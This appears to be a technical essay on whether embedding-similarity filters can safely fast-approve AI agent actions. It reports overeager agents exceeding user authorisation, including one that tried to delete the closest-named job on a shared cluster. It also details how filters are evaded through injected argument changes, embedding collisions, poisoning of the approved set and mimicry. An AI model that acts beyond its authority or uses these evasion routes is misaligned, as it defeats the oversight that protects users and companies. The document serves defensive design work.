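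An opponent can also exploit the system's caution. In a simulation, another model tried to cause errors, at first by asking only hard questions. The system abstained more often, which kept errors down. In an agent filter, abstaining more often means sending more actions for closer review, so an attacker could use the same approach to overload reviewers.

The main obstacle to using Lee and colleagues' method for agent actions is that it requires feedback on whether each answer the system gives is right. For agent actions, this would mean checking whether every fast-approved action was harmful, which is the work that fast approval is meant to avoid. Random audits could provide some of this feedback, but the method would need changes to work with only a sample. Complaints and incidents are a poor substitute because many harmful actions go unnoticed, and the system would count each of those as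 a success and loosen the threshold.

The guarantee is also too weak for rare harm. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and 95% confidence, the bound that Lee and colleagues prove allows errors to exceed the target by about 7.5% of all decisions after 30,000 decisions. This excess is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of decisions, so reducing it to 1 in 20,000 would take about 67 billion decisions, or more than 18,000 years at 10,000 a day. The method would probably do much better than this worst case, but a company could not use the proof to justify letting an agent delete files or send payments unchecked.

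## Whether harmful actions can be made to resemble approved ones

The easiest way to make a harmful action resemble an approved one is to change one argument of a routine action, such as the account that receives a payment. This requires no knowledge of the filter. A more technical attacker can write text whose embedding is close to an approved one even though its meaning is unrelated. Researchers have done this to commercial caching services, succeeding in roughly 80% to 90% of attempts. An attacker can also try to get a harmful example into the approved set. Error rates from ordinary traffic don't predict how often these attacks will work, because conformal guarantees no longer hold once an attacker adapts to the threshold.

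| Route | What the opponent must control | What the opponent must know |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful argument | A value that the agent copies into an action, or the conversation that leads to the action | Roughly what the agent does |
| Text optimised to collide | The wording that the encoder receives, almost exactly | The encoder or a similar one, and a likely approved action |
| Harmful example in the approved set | Something that the company approves and stores | How actions enter the set |

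### One harmful argument

In a prompt injection, an opponent hides instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual assumptions. The opponent controls part of what the tools return, but can't change the user's request, the system's instructions, the model or the tools. The agent still writes the action itself.

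*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes attacks that switch the tool from attacks that change a parameter. In its example of the second, a user asks an agent to split the cost of a team dinner with a colleague. An attacker has added a false "correction" to the transaction record, so the agent halves the wrong total. The tool and recipient are right, and only the amount is wrong. Encoders are poor at representing numbers, so a distance score would probably miss the error.

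*On Task, Off Track* (2026) builds a benchmark from cases like this. Each target is either the agent's legitimate next call with one key argument changed or a call to a related tool on the same objects. Amounts and dates change only slightly, and a substituted recipient must already appear in the task. It is hard to think of a different action closer to the legitimate one.

Agents copy planted values into their calls. In a test with six tools, *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) found that the opponent's argument ended up in the call 88.2% of the time. Adjusting the model's internal activations reduced this to 12.4%. Checking only the choice of tool misses much of this copying. Wang and colleagues compare each tool the agent picks with the tools it had predicted it would need next, and separately trace where the arguments came from. On one set of everyday tasks, attacks succeeded 3.0% of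 the time with both checks and 24.5% without the check on arguments. Embedding the arguments may not help much, as Zavrak's classifiers caught just 36.8% of attacks that altered only tool inputs.

Sometimes no argument is wrong at all. Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACT-Bench*, had simulated customers pressure a retailer's agent into breaking its policy. In one scenario, a customer wants a refund as a new gift card sent to an outside email address, without the approval that this requires. The call could look the same whether or not the approval exists, so a filter that embeds only the call can't tell the permitted refund from the forbidden one. Two defences that Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested reduced failures by only about 8% and 9% on average across six models. (They also count it as a failure if the agent resists the pressure but then doesn't complete the legitimate part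 of the request.)

### Text optimised to collide

The best evidence on deliberate collisions comes from semantic caches, which save money by storing a language model's answers and reusing one when a new question's embedding is close to an earlier one's. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an attacker submits a question designed to match someone else's.

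In their conceptual argument, they compare an embedding to a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a piece of data and used to check its identity. A good hash has an avalanche effect, which under one strict definition means that flipping a single bit of the input flips each bit of the output with a probability of 50%. Different inputs can still share a hash, but nobody can find such a pair in practice, because small changes to the input give no clue about which way the output will move. A semantic cache, by contrast, can only recognise a rephrased question if small changes in wording produce small changes in the embedding. That smoothness also lets an attacker approach a target gradually, so a cache key that tolerates rewording can't resist collisions as a cryptographic hash does.

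This argument shows that similarity can't offer a cryptographic guarantee, but it doesn't show that harmful collisions must exist. A perfect encoder would place two actions close together only if they had the same effect. It would tolerate rewording, and all its collisions would be harmless. Experiments have to measure how far real encoders fall short of this.

For each of 50 ordinary questions, Zhang and colleagues wrote a malicious query meant to collide with it in a cache that reused answers when cosine similarity was at least 0.80. About 86% of the ordinary questions then retrieved the malicious entry. None did without an attack, so a test on normal traffic would have missed the problem. The attack succeeded 81% of the time on Amazon's caching service and 88% on Microsoft's. The success rate fell only gradually as the threshold rose to 0.90, which is equivalent to the 0.10 distance in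 the earlier examples.

In the main experiment, the attacker had no access to the cache's own encoder and used a different public one instead. The next table shows how often collisions built with one encoder worked on another.

| Encoder in the cache | Built with MiniLM | Built with GTE | Built with E5 | Built with BGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 93% | 80% | 56% | 51% |
| GTE | 79% | 92% | 60% | 56% |
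| E5 | 54% | 58% | 94% | 87% |
| BGE | 50% | 53% | 82% | 93% |

MiniLM and GTE behave alike, as do E5 and BGE, and attacks transfer within each pair 79% to 87% of the time. For other pairings, the rate is 50% to 60%. The main experiment attacked E5 using BGE as the stand-in, the most favourable combination of different encoders in the table, so its 86% success rate is probably high for an attacker who has to guess the encoder. Even so, all four encoders are small public models, and a 50% success rate is enough for an attacker who can try again.

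### From a cache to an approval filter

An attacker can try to get a harmful action past an approval filter by imitating whichever of several thousand approved examples is easiest to imitate. Somebody has already vetted those examples, and the harm comes from the new action, so the attacker doesn't need to plant anything first. Attacking a cache does require planting text, which the cache stores without review and which causes harm later, when an innocent question matches it.

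On the other hand, the text of a harmful action still has to work as an action. An attacker can add words to a chatbot question that change its embedding and have no other effect. An email body or a long script also has room for such words, but a file path or an account number does not.

The attacker's control over the text that the filter compares also matters. A person who types into a cache controls that text exactly, and so does a customer if the filter embeds the customer's own words. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page can influence the text only through the agent, which may shorten or reword what it reads. A short value such as an address usually comes through unchanged, but a carefully tuned paragraph may not. An agent pursuing a harmful goal of its own would be a greater threat than either, because it writes the action directly and may have seen which earlier actions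 ran without review.

*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that collisions are harder to produce when the opponent has to work through a model. Its cache compares both the questions and the first 20 tokens (roughly, words) of the answers. The opponent can write the question freely but can influence the answer only through the model. The researchers started with 200 malicious queries that already produced the intended answer, then tried to optimise them to pass both comparisons. For one type of attack, 137 passed the comparison of questions and 4 passed both. For another, 13 passed the comparison of questions and none passed both.

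However, the opponent in that test had a harder task than one who targets an agent, because the answer had to resemble the genuine one but say something quite different. A harmful payment can differ from an approved one by one digit. An opponent who can inject instructions into what an agent reads therefore has little reason to optimise text when changing an argument of the action is enough.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on false matches, which might seem to settle the matter for approval filters too. Let *h* be the share of all queries that match a stored entry, and *c* the share for which the stored answer would be correct. Correct matches can't make up more than *c* of all queries, so at least *h* − *c* must be wrong matches. As a share of the matches, that is at least

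1 − *c* / *h*

If a stored answer suits 1% of questions and the cache returns it for 2%, at least half of those returns are wrong. For an approval filter, *c* is the share of actions that are harmless. In the example company this is 0.999, and the filter approves about 95% of actions, so the lower bound on the share of approved actions that are harmful is 1 − 0.999 / 0.95, or about −0.05. This is uninformative, because a share can't be negative. The bound rises above zero only if the filter approves more than 99.9% of actions. Even if the filter approves everything, the bound is 0.001, the share of all actions that are harmful. The formula also doesn't depend on similarity and would hold for a rule that approved actions at random, so the case against trusting similarity rests on the experiments rather than this bound.

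### Harmful examples in the approved set

To plant a harmful example in the set of known-safe actions, an opponent needs the company to approve the action and then store it. If the set grows from users' approvals, one tired user approving the action is enough. An injected instruction could make the agent request that approval.

Older anomaly detectors took more effort to fool. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) examined a detector that keeps recalculating the centre of normal network traffic and flags whatever lies too far from it. The detector started with 250 normal examples. Depending on the attack, an opponent had to overwrite between 0 and 88 examples (up to 35% of the starting number) before the detector accepted the attack as normal. Each new example moves the centre only slightly. A nearest-neighbour filter doesn't average its examples, so one bad example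 is enough to fool it.

A filter that adds its own fast approvals to the safe set is particularly vulnerable, because the set can drift away from the actions that reviewers examined. With a threshold cosine distance of 0.10, each new action could lie up to about 26 degrees from the last. Four such steps could reach an embedding at right angles to the one a reviewer examined, where their cosine similarity is zero. Requiring the deeper check before an action enters the set prevents this drift. An opponent would then have to get a harmful action past the deeper check, but after one success, similar actions would get fast approval until somebody removed the example.

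### Mimicry in intrusion detection

Security researchers met the same problem more than twenty years ago. In the 1990s they began building intrusion detectors that learned a program's normal behaviour from its system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file or start another program. One detector, pH, recorded every sequence of six calls that a program made in normal use and reacted to sequences it had not seen.

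Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, introduced the term "mimicry attack" for an intrusion disguised as normal behaviour. They took a published attack on a file server that the detector pH could catch and reworked it to use only call sequences that pH had learned as normal. The reworked attack had more than 100 calls, of which eight did the damage and the rest disguised them. It caused no mismatches, so no threshold setting would have caught it.

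They also noticed that nearly all such detectors ignored arguments, so opening a shared library to read it looked the same as opening the password file to write to it. They advised checking arguments and keeping the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible, since each extra entry gives an attacker more behaviour to imitate. They assumed that an attacker could guess most of that record, because the same software behaves alike on different machines. The same assumption applies to coding agents, which run much the same tests and file commands in every company.

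The demonstration covered one attack, one server program and one detector. Wagner and Soto checked the sequence against the learned record but did not run it on a protected machine. Later work suggests the problem is general. *SoK* (2026), a review of intrusion detection on individual computers, cites a study in which mimicry evaded every detector tested without changing what the attack did. The detectors in that study analyse provenance graphs, which record how programs, files and network connections have affected one another.

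Some newer detectors report better results:

- *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) uses seven detectors and raises an alarm when at least four agree. Adding 1,000 to 5,000 camouflage links to the graph reduced its accuracy only modestly.
- *ProvAgent* (2026) learns what each kind of program normally does, so borrowed behaviour looks out of place. Its performance stayed stable.
- *IDSMorph* (2026), which monitors network traffic, lost less than 3 points when attacks copied both the content of normal traffic and the way users interact with services.

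These results are encouraging but probably overstate how well the detectors work. The first two systems faced an existing attack that other researchers had designed against earlier detectors, which is a weaker test than an attacker who studies the new one. *IDSMorph* acknowledges that an attack imitating all the observed accesses could remove the evidence it relies on. *ProvAgent*'s approach applies most directly to AI agents, where it would mean keeping separate sets of approved behaviour for different tools and environments.

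### Out-of-distribution detectors under attack

The methods that supplied the distance scores have performed badly against deliberate attacks. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) altered unfamiliar images so that detectors would accept them, changing each pixel by no more than about 3% of its range. On the CIFAR-10 dataset, the AUROC of seven existing detectors fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, which means they usually rated the altered images as more normal than the real normal ones.

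Their own defence adds random noise to an image 25 times and uses the median and spread of the resulting scores. It raised the best AUROC under attack to 0.59. With the threshold set to pass 95% of normal images, it still accepted 82% of altered ones. In *RODEO* (2025), a detector trained to withstand such changes scored 83.7% on ordinary images and 63.5% under attack, while another detector's score fell from 86.5% to 0.3%.

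Text is harder to alter than images, because a pixel can change by an invisible amount while a command changes by whole characters, and most changes break it. The main results of Stoica and colleagues also leave out the nearest-neighbour score. Their figures are therefore a poor estimate of how an action filter would perform, but they show that a good AUROC on untampered inputs is very weak evidence of good performance on tampered ones.

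### Voting over several neighbours

A popular proposal is to compare each action with several stored examples instead of one. A developer's draft from May 2026 describes an agent monitor that stores 7,369 examples, each marked safe or unsafe, and classifies an action by a vote of the nearest ones, with closer examples counting for more. On 150 hand-written cases, F1 rose from 0.72 with one neighbour to 0.80 with three and 0.84 with five, then fell to 0.83 with seven. The developer argues that the score rose because an opponent must now get close to several examples at once, and considers this much harder.

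That explanation fails when the approved examples are close together. Suppose an approved set contains 500 test commands, all within a cosine distance of 0.01 of one another, or about 8 degrees. A harmful command lies 0.04 from one of them, or about 16 degrees, the same distance as between the reversed drug instruction and its original. Angles between embeddings obey the triangle inequality, so the harmful command is at most about 24 degrees from each of the other 499, a cosine distance of about 0.09. With a threshold of 0.10, a vote among 3, 5 or 500 neighbours therefore gives the same result as checking only the nearest one.

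Dense clusters hold the commands that agents run most often, which are also the easiest for an opponent to guess. Voting does help where a harmful example stands alone, like the mistakenly approved email described earlier. It also forces an opponent who plants examples to plant several, provided the filter doesn't count copies. The draft's gain probably comes from smoothing over unrepresentative examples. Hand-written cases don't test whether an opponent can adapt to the vote, and the number of neighbours, five, was chosen using the same cases that the draft reports.

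### Exact matching of paths and recipients

Exact checks are the best protection against a single harmful argument in an action. If a payment must go to an account on a list, a payment to any other account fails the check, however the request is worded.

An exact rule for fast approval sends any command that doesn't match to a deeper check, so an attacker gains nothing by rewriting a command to avoid a match. Exact rules have a bad reputation in security because attackers can evade the ones that look for known attacks, where a command that doesn't match goes unnoticed. *You Cannot Escape Me* (2023) found that rewriting a command without changing its effect evaded almost half of the widely used detection rules it analysed. A program that applies an approval rule must work out which file a path leads to before comparing, because a link inside an approved folder can point somewhere else.

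A value can also be acceptable in general and wrong for the task. The substituted recipients in *On Task, Off Track* already appear in the user's task or the session, so many would be on any reasonable list of approved recipients. Catching them requires knowing why the agent chose that recipient. To find out, Wang and colleagues use embeddings to search earlier tool outputs for passages that resemble the action, not to approve the action. A language model then judges whether those passages contain planted instructions. On a benchmark of long tasks, this cut the attack success rate from 51% to 2% but increased the average task time from 54 to 106 seconds.

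Another gap is that different tools can have the same effect. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a company that requires approval for emails to outsiders. An agent can send an outsider the same information by adding them to a meeting, since the calendar sends an invitation with the details. The architecture therefore attaches the approval rule to the capability of sending information outside the company rather than to the email tool, though somebody still has to list every tool that has this capability.

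### Removing the agent's own descriptions

Agents often attach a sentence to an action that explains its purpose, such as "clean up temporary files before the build". If the filter embeds that sentence, an injected or misbehaving agent can make an action look familiar without changing what it does. Suppose an encoder simply averaged the parts of a text, and three quarters of the text matched an approved action while the remaining quarter, the command itself, was unrelated. The cosine similarity would be 3/√10, or about 0.95, and the distance of 0.05 would be small enough for fast approval. Real encoders don't average this neatly, but a familiar explanation would still make the action look more like an approved one.

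The remedy is to embed only what the tool will use. This takes little work and seems worth doing in every case, but it can't remove free text that is part of the action. The body of an email has to stay because it could contain leaked customer data, and an opponent can surround the leak with ordinary sentences. A filter could embed each sentence separately and keep the largest distance, but it would then escalate more actions needlessly.

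### Several encoders, or a private one

A filter can require an action to be close to the approved set under two or more encoders. By the transfer rates above, a second encoder of a different type would stop 40% to 50% of collisions built for the first. Liang and colleagues found similar rates, with 23% to 65% of one set of collisions also working on other families of encoders. They report that encoders make related mistakes, so combining them gives much less protection than if they failed independently, in which case a few would stop almost everything. Their caches also reused fewer legitimate answers when several encoders had to agree. An opponent who knows which encoders are in use can optimise against all of them at once.

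Extra encoders help even less when an argument has been changed. Most encoders made the same mistake on Cao's negated headline, so a second encoder would often be wrong in the same way as the first.

Keeping the encoder private has similar limits. Zhang and colleagues tested a light version of this, in which the cache adds a secret string to every text before embedding it. At best, this lowered the hit rate by 21 percentage points, from above 80% to somewhat above 60%. A company could train its own encoder instead, but collisions can transfer to an encoder that the opponent has never seen. An opponent who can tell whether an action ran at once or waited for review can also learn about the boundary by trial and error. Secrecy makes optimised collisions harder to produce, but it doesn't help detect a wrong account number.

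In tests by Liang and colleagues, the cache defence that worked best compared the opening words of the answers, which an opponent controls less. It lowered the success rate of one attack from 95% to 1%, and the cache still reused 93% of the answers it should have. Filters that reject improbable wording lowered the attack's success rate only to 93%. For an agent, the nearest equivalent would be to compare the effects of an action, such as the files that a trial run in a sandbox changes or the addresses it tries to contact. Such a check has to cover the whole action, because 17% of attempts got past the comparison of opening words when an opponent made the model give a correct answer before the malicious content.

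## Deciding what a similarity score may trigger

A misleading match does harm only if it lets an action skip a check that would have stopped it. The harm from a collision or an altered argument therefore depends on how the system uses the score, and a designer has at least three options.

### Three designs

In the first design, as in the basic rule, the system approves any action that is similar enough to known-safe behaviour. If a harmful action meets that threshold, no other check can stop it, and the company bears the full harm.

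In the second design, similarity can only add scrutiny. Permission rules or a model reviewer decide first, and the score can then send an action they would allow to a further check, but it can't allow an action they would stop. A harmful action that looks familiar runs only if the first check allows it, and in that case it would have run without the score too. An attacker who makes a harmful action resemble a safe one therefore avoids only the extra check. The monitor that Feng and colleagues built worked this way. The drawbacks are that tired reviewers receive more harmless actions, and that a company that trusts the score may let its other checks become less strict.

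In the third design, similarity orders the review queue, with the least familiar actions first. The harm a misleading match can do depends on what happens to the actions at the back. If every action waits for review before it runs, a harmful action that looks familiar just waits longer. If actions run before review, reviewers discover the harm late, which matters little for a file edit that someone can revert but a great deal for a leaked customer list. If actions still unread at the end of the day run without review, the queue works like the first design, with a threshold that gets looser on busy days.

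### The daily count

Suppose the example company's filter escalates 5% of harmless actions and 40% of harmful ones. The 40% is an assumption, close to Zavrak's 37% for attacks on tool inputs and the 45% average for Feng and colleagues' combined monitor. Each day the filter escalates about 500 harmless actions and 4 harmful ones. Under the first design, the other 9,496 actions get fast approval, and 99.94% of them are harmless.

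That percentage is less reassuring than it sounds, because approving every action without review would give 99.90%. The fast approvals include 6 of the day's 10 harmful actions. The table shows how the results change under different assumptions.

| Harmful actions a day | Harmless escalated | Harmful escalated | Escalations a day | Harmful actions with fast approval | Fast approvals that are harmless | Average harm above which checking them pays |
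|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 504 | 6 | 99.94% | $790 |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 500 | 9.5 | 99.90% | $500 |
| 10 | 5% | 80% | 508 | 2 | 99.98% | $2,370 |
| 10 | 20% | 60% | 2,004 | 4 | 99.95% | $1,000 |
| 100 | 5% | 40% | 535 | 60 | 99.37% | $79 |

The last column applies the earlier break-even calculation to the fast approvals. In the first row, about 1 in 1,580 fast approvals is harmful, so a 50-cent check that catches the problem pays for itself once the average harm exceeds $790. A filter that catches 80% of harmful actions raises this break-even point to $2,370, still far below the cost of a lost production database. In the second row, the filter does no better than chance, yet 99.90% of its fast approvals are harmless. In the last row, with ten times as many harmful actions, the break-even point falls to $79.

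The same score works better for ordering a review queue. Reviewers who have time for 504 actions a day will see a harmful one about every two days if they pick at random, and four a day if they start with the least familiar. That eightfold gain is worth having, but the score is still a poor reason to skip review, because six harmful actions remain further back in the queue.

### Effects and permissions come first

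Under the first row's assumptions, a close match multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by 0.60 / 0.95, or 0.63. The kind of action affects the odds much more. In the earlier example, about one deletion in 200 was harmful, compared with one file read in 40,000. If the filter works equally well on both, a close match lowers the risk to about 1 in 320 for deletions and 1 in 63,000 for reads. With an average harm of $10,000, a check breaks even when the chance of harm is 1 in 20,000. The score therefore doesn't change either decision, because reads can run without a match and deletions need a check even with a match.

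Checking an action may not be worth the cost if the action is easy to reverse. If a backup lets someone undo a deletion with $20 of staff time, a 50-cent check is worthwhile only when the chance that the deletion will need undoing is above 1 in 40. The chance for a typical deletion is lower, so checking it is no longer worth the money.

A sensible order of rules would be:

1. Block any action that company policy forbids.
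2. Ask for permission if the action needs one that nobody has given.
3. Send an action to a deeper check if nobody could undo it, if it sends information outside the company, or if the program can't determine its effect.
4. Let fixed rules or a quick model decide the rest, and let a high distance score add a check.

The score could also be used to approve actions at the fourth step, where mistakes matter least, but this would probably save little because fixed rules already let most harmless actions through. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, only 720 left the sandbox and needed a reviewer, and those are the actions with the most potential for harm. Approving 95% of them by similarity would save 684 model reviews a day, or about 11 minutes of waiting at one second per review.

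### What the text of an action leaves out

A distance score can't easily reflect permission, because the text of an action usually doesn't record it. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks every tool call against rules written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check proofs. The rules draw on trusted records of the customer's account, the agent's earlier calls and the customer's confirmations. In simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company, the system stopped 1,702 calls by five Qwen models. The table gives the reasons, apart from 72 technical faults. Some calls broke more than one kind of rule.

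| Reason for stopping the call | Calls | What the check has to know |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lacked authority | 572 | Who owns the record and what the customer has confirmed |
| The call was invalid | 551 | Which tools the agent may use, and their format |
| An earlier step was missing or repeated | 411 | What the agent has already done |
| Policy ruled out the action | 313 | The company's rules and the facts of the case |
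| The record was in the wrong state | 157 | For example, whether a flight has already left |

Only the invalid calls can mostly be recognised from the text, and an exact check does this better than a distance score. Of the 572 calls without authority, 338 would have changed something the customer hadn't confirmed, and 268 concerned someone else's record.

On a second benchmark, built around attacks, 60% of the stopped calls lacked authority. The researchers had given the agents no permission to write anything, which weakens this evidence. The share was similar in harmless sessions, at 62%, and success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The first benchmark is the better guide, although its customers were simulated and its models were fairly small.

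Approval in this system is also much narrower than in an approved set. A customer's confirmation covers one action with exact arguments, expires if the relevant records change, and can be used only once.

The system can also give the agent a reason for a refusal. When agents were told which rule they had broken, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and they eventually completed 9.1% of the refused actions properly, compared with 5.5% when they were given no reason. A refusal that says only "too far from the approved set" doesn't tell the agent what to correct. But such rules take work to write. Sankar and colleagues needed 583 lines to cover 43 tools, and the proofs can't detect a missing rule.

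### Anthropic's automatic approvals

Claude Code's auto mode is a deployed alternative that judges effects and authorisation directly. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, an action can pass through three stages:

1. **Fixed allowances.** Reading files, searching them and editing files inside the project need no model review. Users' narrow permission rules still apply, but auto mode sets aside broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python program.
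2. **A quick classifier.** For everything else, a language model gives a one-word decision on whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
3. **A reasoning stage.** If the quick classifier objects, the model examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

Like AESOP, the system uses slow reasoning for only a minority of cases, but its quick stage examines both the user's request and the agent's proposed action. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, 52 real cases in which an agent tried to go beyond what the user authorised, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

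| Stage | Harmless actions flagged | Real overeager actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick classifier alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick classifier and reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 8% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out anything nobody noticed.

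The reasoning stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 20, but it let through roughly five of the 52 dangerous actions that the quick stage had caught. A company should therefore measure the two stages separately.

If these rates held for the example company, about 850 harmless actions a day would reach the reasoning stage, the system would wrongly block 40 of them, and 1.7 harmful actions would run. With the similarity filter in front, about 6.7 harmful actions would run, made up of the 6 that get fast approval and 17% of the 4 that don't. At $10,000 each, the extra harmful actions would cost about $50,000 a day, and the filter would skip some 9,500 model reviews. Skipping them would be worthwhile only if each review cost more than $5. The loss would be smaller if the filter and the classifier tended to miss the same actions, but it would have to be far smaller to change the conclusion.

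In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, a user had said "Clean up the PR", which doesn't authorise overwriting a branch's history, or had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A filter that grants approval by similarity is designed to treat an earlier approval as permission for a similar action, which is an error in Anthropic's system.

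In one of the incidents behind auto mode, the agent itself acted on a similarity match. A user asked it to "cancel my job", and it searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Auto mode blocks this because the job might belong to someone else.

Anthropic also tested different inputs for the classifier, which normally receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. Adding those made it worse at catching overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. A filter that embeds only the action has the same handicap because it also lacks the user's messages.

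### What has changed since March

New interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in current versions of Claude Code now start in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* as of 2 December 2026. Some limits now apply in every mode, such as the rule that no permission rule can pre-approve a command that Claude Code recognises as deleting a critical folder.

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* sets a similar order of precedence. Users' "deny" and "ask" rules come first, and the classifier can't override them. Within the classifier, hard denials, which cover sending private data outside, block an action even if the user wants it. Listed exceptions or an explicit request can override softer denials. The request has to describe the exact action, so asking Claude to clean up a repository doesn't authorise a forced push, but asking it to force-push the branch does.

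The classifier also gets more information about what an action would do. Before code leaves the machine, it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, and before a command that could discard unsaved work, it is given details of what would be lost. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the system, Anthropic strengthened it mainly by adding context of this kind, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also loosened at least one rule. In March, pushing code directly to a project's main branch was on the block list, but auto mode now allows it by default and still checks the content.

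Auto mode does reuse some approvals. Anthropic explains that once the classifier has allowed a connection to a particular network host and port, the approval lasts until new content enters the conversation or the permission rules change. Requiring an exact match and a short lifetime avoids most of the problems of an approved set, but it saves fewer reviews.

### How much the deeper check catches

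A deeper check by a person may catch very little. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. They stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped only 6 commands that the classifier missed, so having them review everything the classifier allowed would have raised the total only from 937 to 943. Their attention also faded during a session. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

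The testers worked in a prepared environment with none of their own code at stake, so they may have taken less care than an engineer on a live system would. The dangerous commands were also blatant, which may have made them easier for the classifier to catch, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The trial is consistent with that advice, because it measured how people click through routine prompts, not how they inspect one important change. But someone who gets 504 prompts a day from a filter will click through them as routine. At the testers' rate, that person would stop one of the four escalated harmful actions about every two days.

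Evidence from real sessions is consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Better information can make human review much more effective. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what the user said and where the file's contents came from.

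They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer judged six harmless requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
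| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of rearranging them is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 20-point reduction in unsafe approvals to a 4-point increase. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, the last screen gave no advantage over the log: reviewers approved 7 of 30 with each.

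With the short description, reviewers would spend 2.3 hours a day on the example company's 504 escalations, stop 1.8 of the 4 harmful actions and refuse about 42 harmless ones. With the last screen, they would spend 4.6 hours, stop 3 and refuse about 71. These figures are probably optimistic, because half the requests in the study were unsafe, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the company's escalations, and people who seldom see a problem tend to stop looking for one. Still, if the average harm is $10,000, stopping one more harmful action a day would easily justify the extra 2.3 hours of work. This is also a good reason to use similarity to order a queue, since reviewers who read fewer requests can spend longer on each.

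The program that gathers the facts for the last screen can also block actions by itself. It records which files came from which data and compares the effect of the next action with the user's instructions. In tests with two agents, each attacked in 120 runs, it cut the runs that ended in an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer harmless runs. When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with the user's instructions, the share of multi-step violations the program caught fell from 86.2% to 37.5%, and false alarms tripled. The program also depends on complete records, and caught only 63.8% when some were missing.

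A check on consequences took a median of 24 milliseconds and did not call a language model. The smaller encoder in AESOP took about as long to compute one embedding, though on different hardware. So if a company can keep the necessary records, speed is not a reason to prefer a similarity score to this check.

Model reviewers have weaknesses too. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that checks an action in about 0.6 seconds, then sorted its 575 mistakes on test collections by hand. Of the 307 false alarms, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools. The 268 misses were more varied. The model overlooked malicious intent in 19.8% of them, violations of authorisation or privacy in 17.5%, and harms that developed over several steps in another 17.5%.

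Letting a match cancel an alarm might remove some of those false alarms, but it would also bring back the first design, because a payment to an attacker's account resembles hundreds of earlier payments just as a routine one does. It would be safer to show the reviewer the closest approved action beside the flagged one, with the differences marked, so that a changed account number would stand out. A company would need to test this first, since a familiar example could also reassure reviewers who ought to be suspicious.

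## Auditing fast approvals and keeping the approved set current

Reviewers examine the actions a filter escalates, so a company's records will show nearly all of the needless escalations. The records will show hardly any of the harmful actions that got fast approval, because usually nobody examines those. To measure false approvals in real traffic, someone has to go back and check some of the actions that ran.

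### Labels missing where they matter most

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) uses "selective labels" for data in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed. A version of this problem in medicine is called verification bias. Doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients they already suspect of being ill, so a study of those patients gives a biased estimate of the first test's accuracy.

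Learning from such data can go badly wrong. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which every accepted case turns out well. Retraining on accepted cases alone pushes the model's single parameter to the highest value allowed, regardless of how the rejected cases would have turned out. A bank that learns only from the loans it made still finds out which of them were bad, whereas a filter for agent actions gets labels for the actions it stopped but none for those it let run.

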